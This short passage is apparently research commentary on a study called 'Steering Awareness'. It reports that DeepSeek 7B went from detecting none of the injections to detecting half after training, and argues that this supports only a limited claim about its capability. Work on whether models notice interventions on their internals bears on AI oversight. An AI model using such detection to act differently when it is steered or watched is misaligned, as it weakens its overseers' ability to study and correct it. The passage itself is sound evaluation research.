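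In the later version of *Steering Awareness*, DeepSeek 7B went from detecting 0% of injections to detecting 50% after it was trained on the task. The original model counts as capable if one success is enough, however it was obtained, but not if only the unaltered model's performance counts. This result supports the more limited claim that the model can learn to detect injections from labelled examples.
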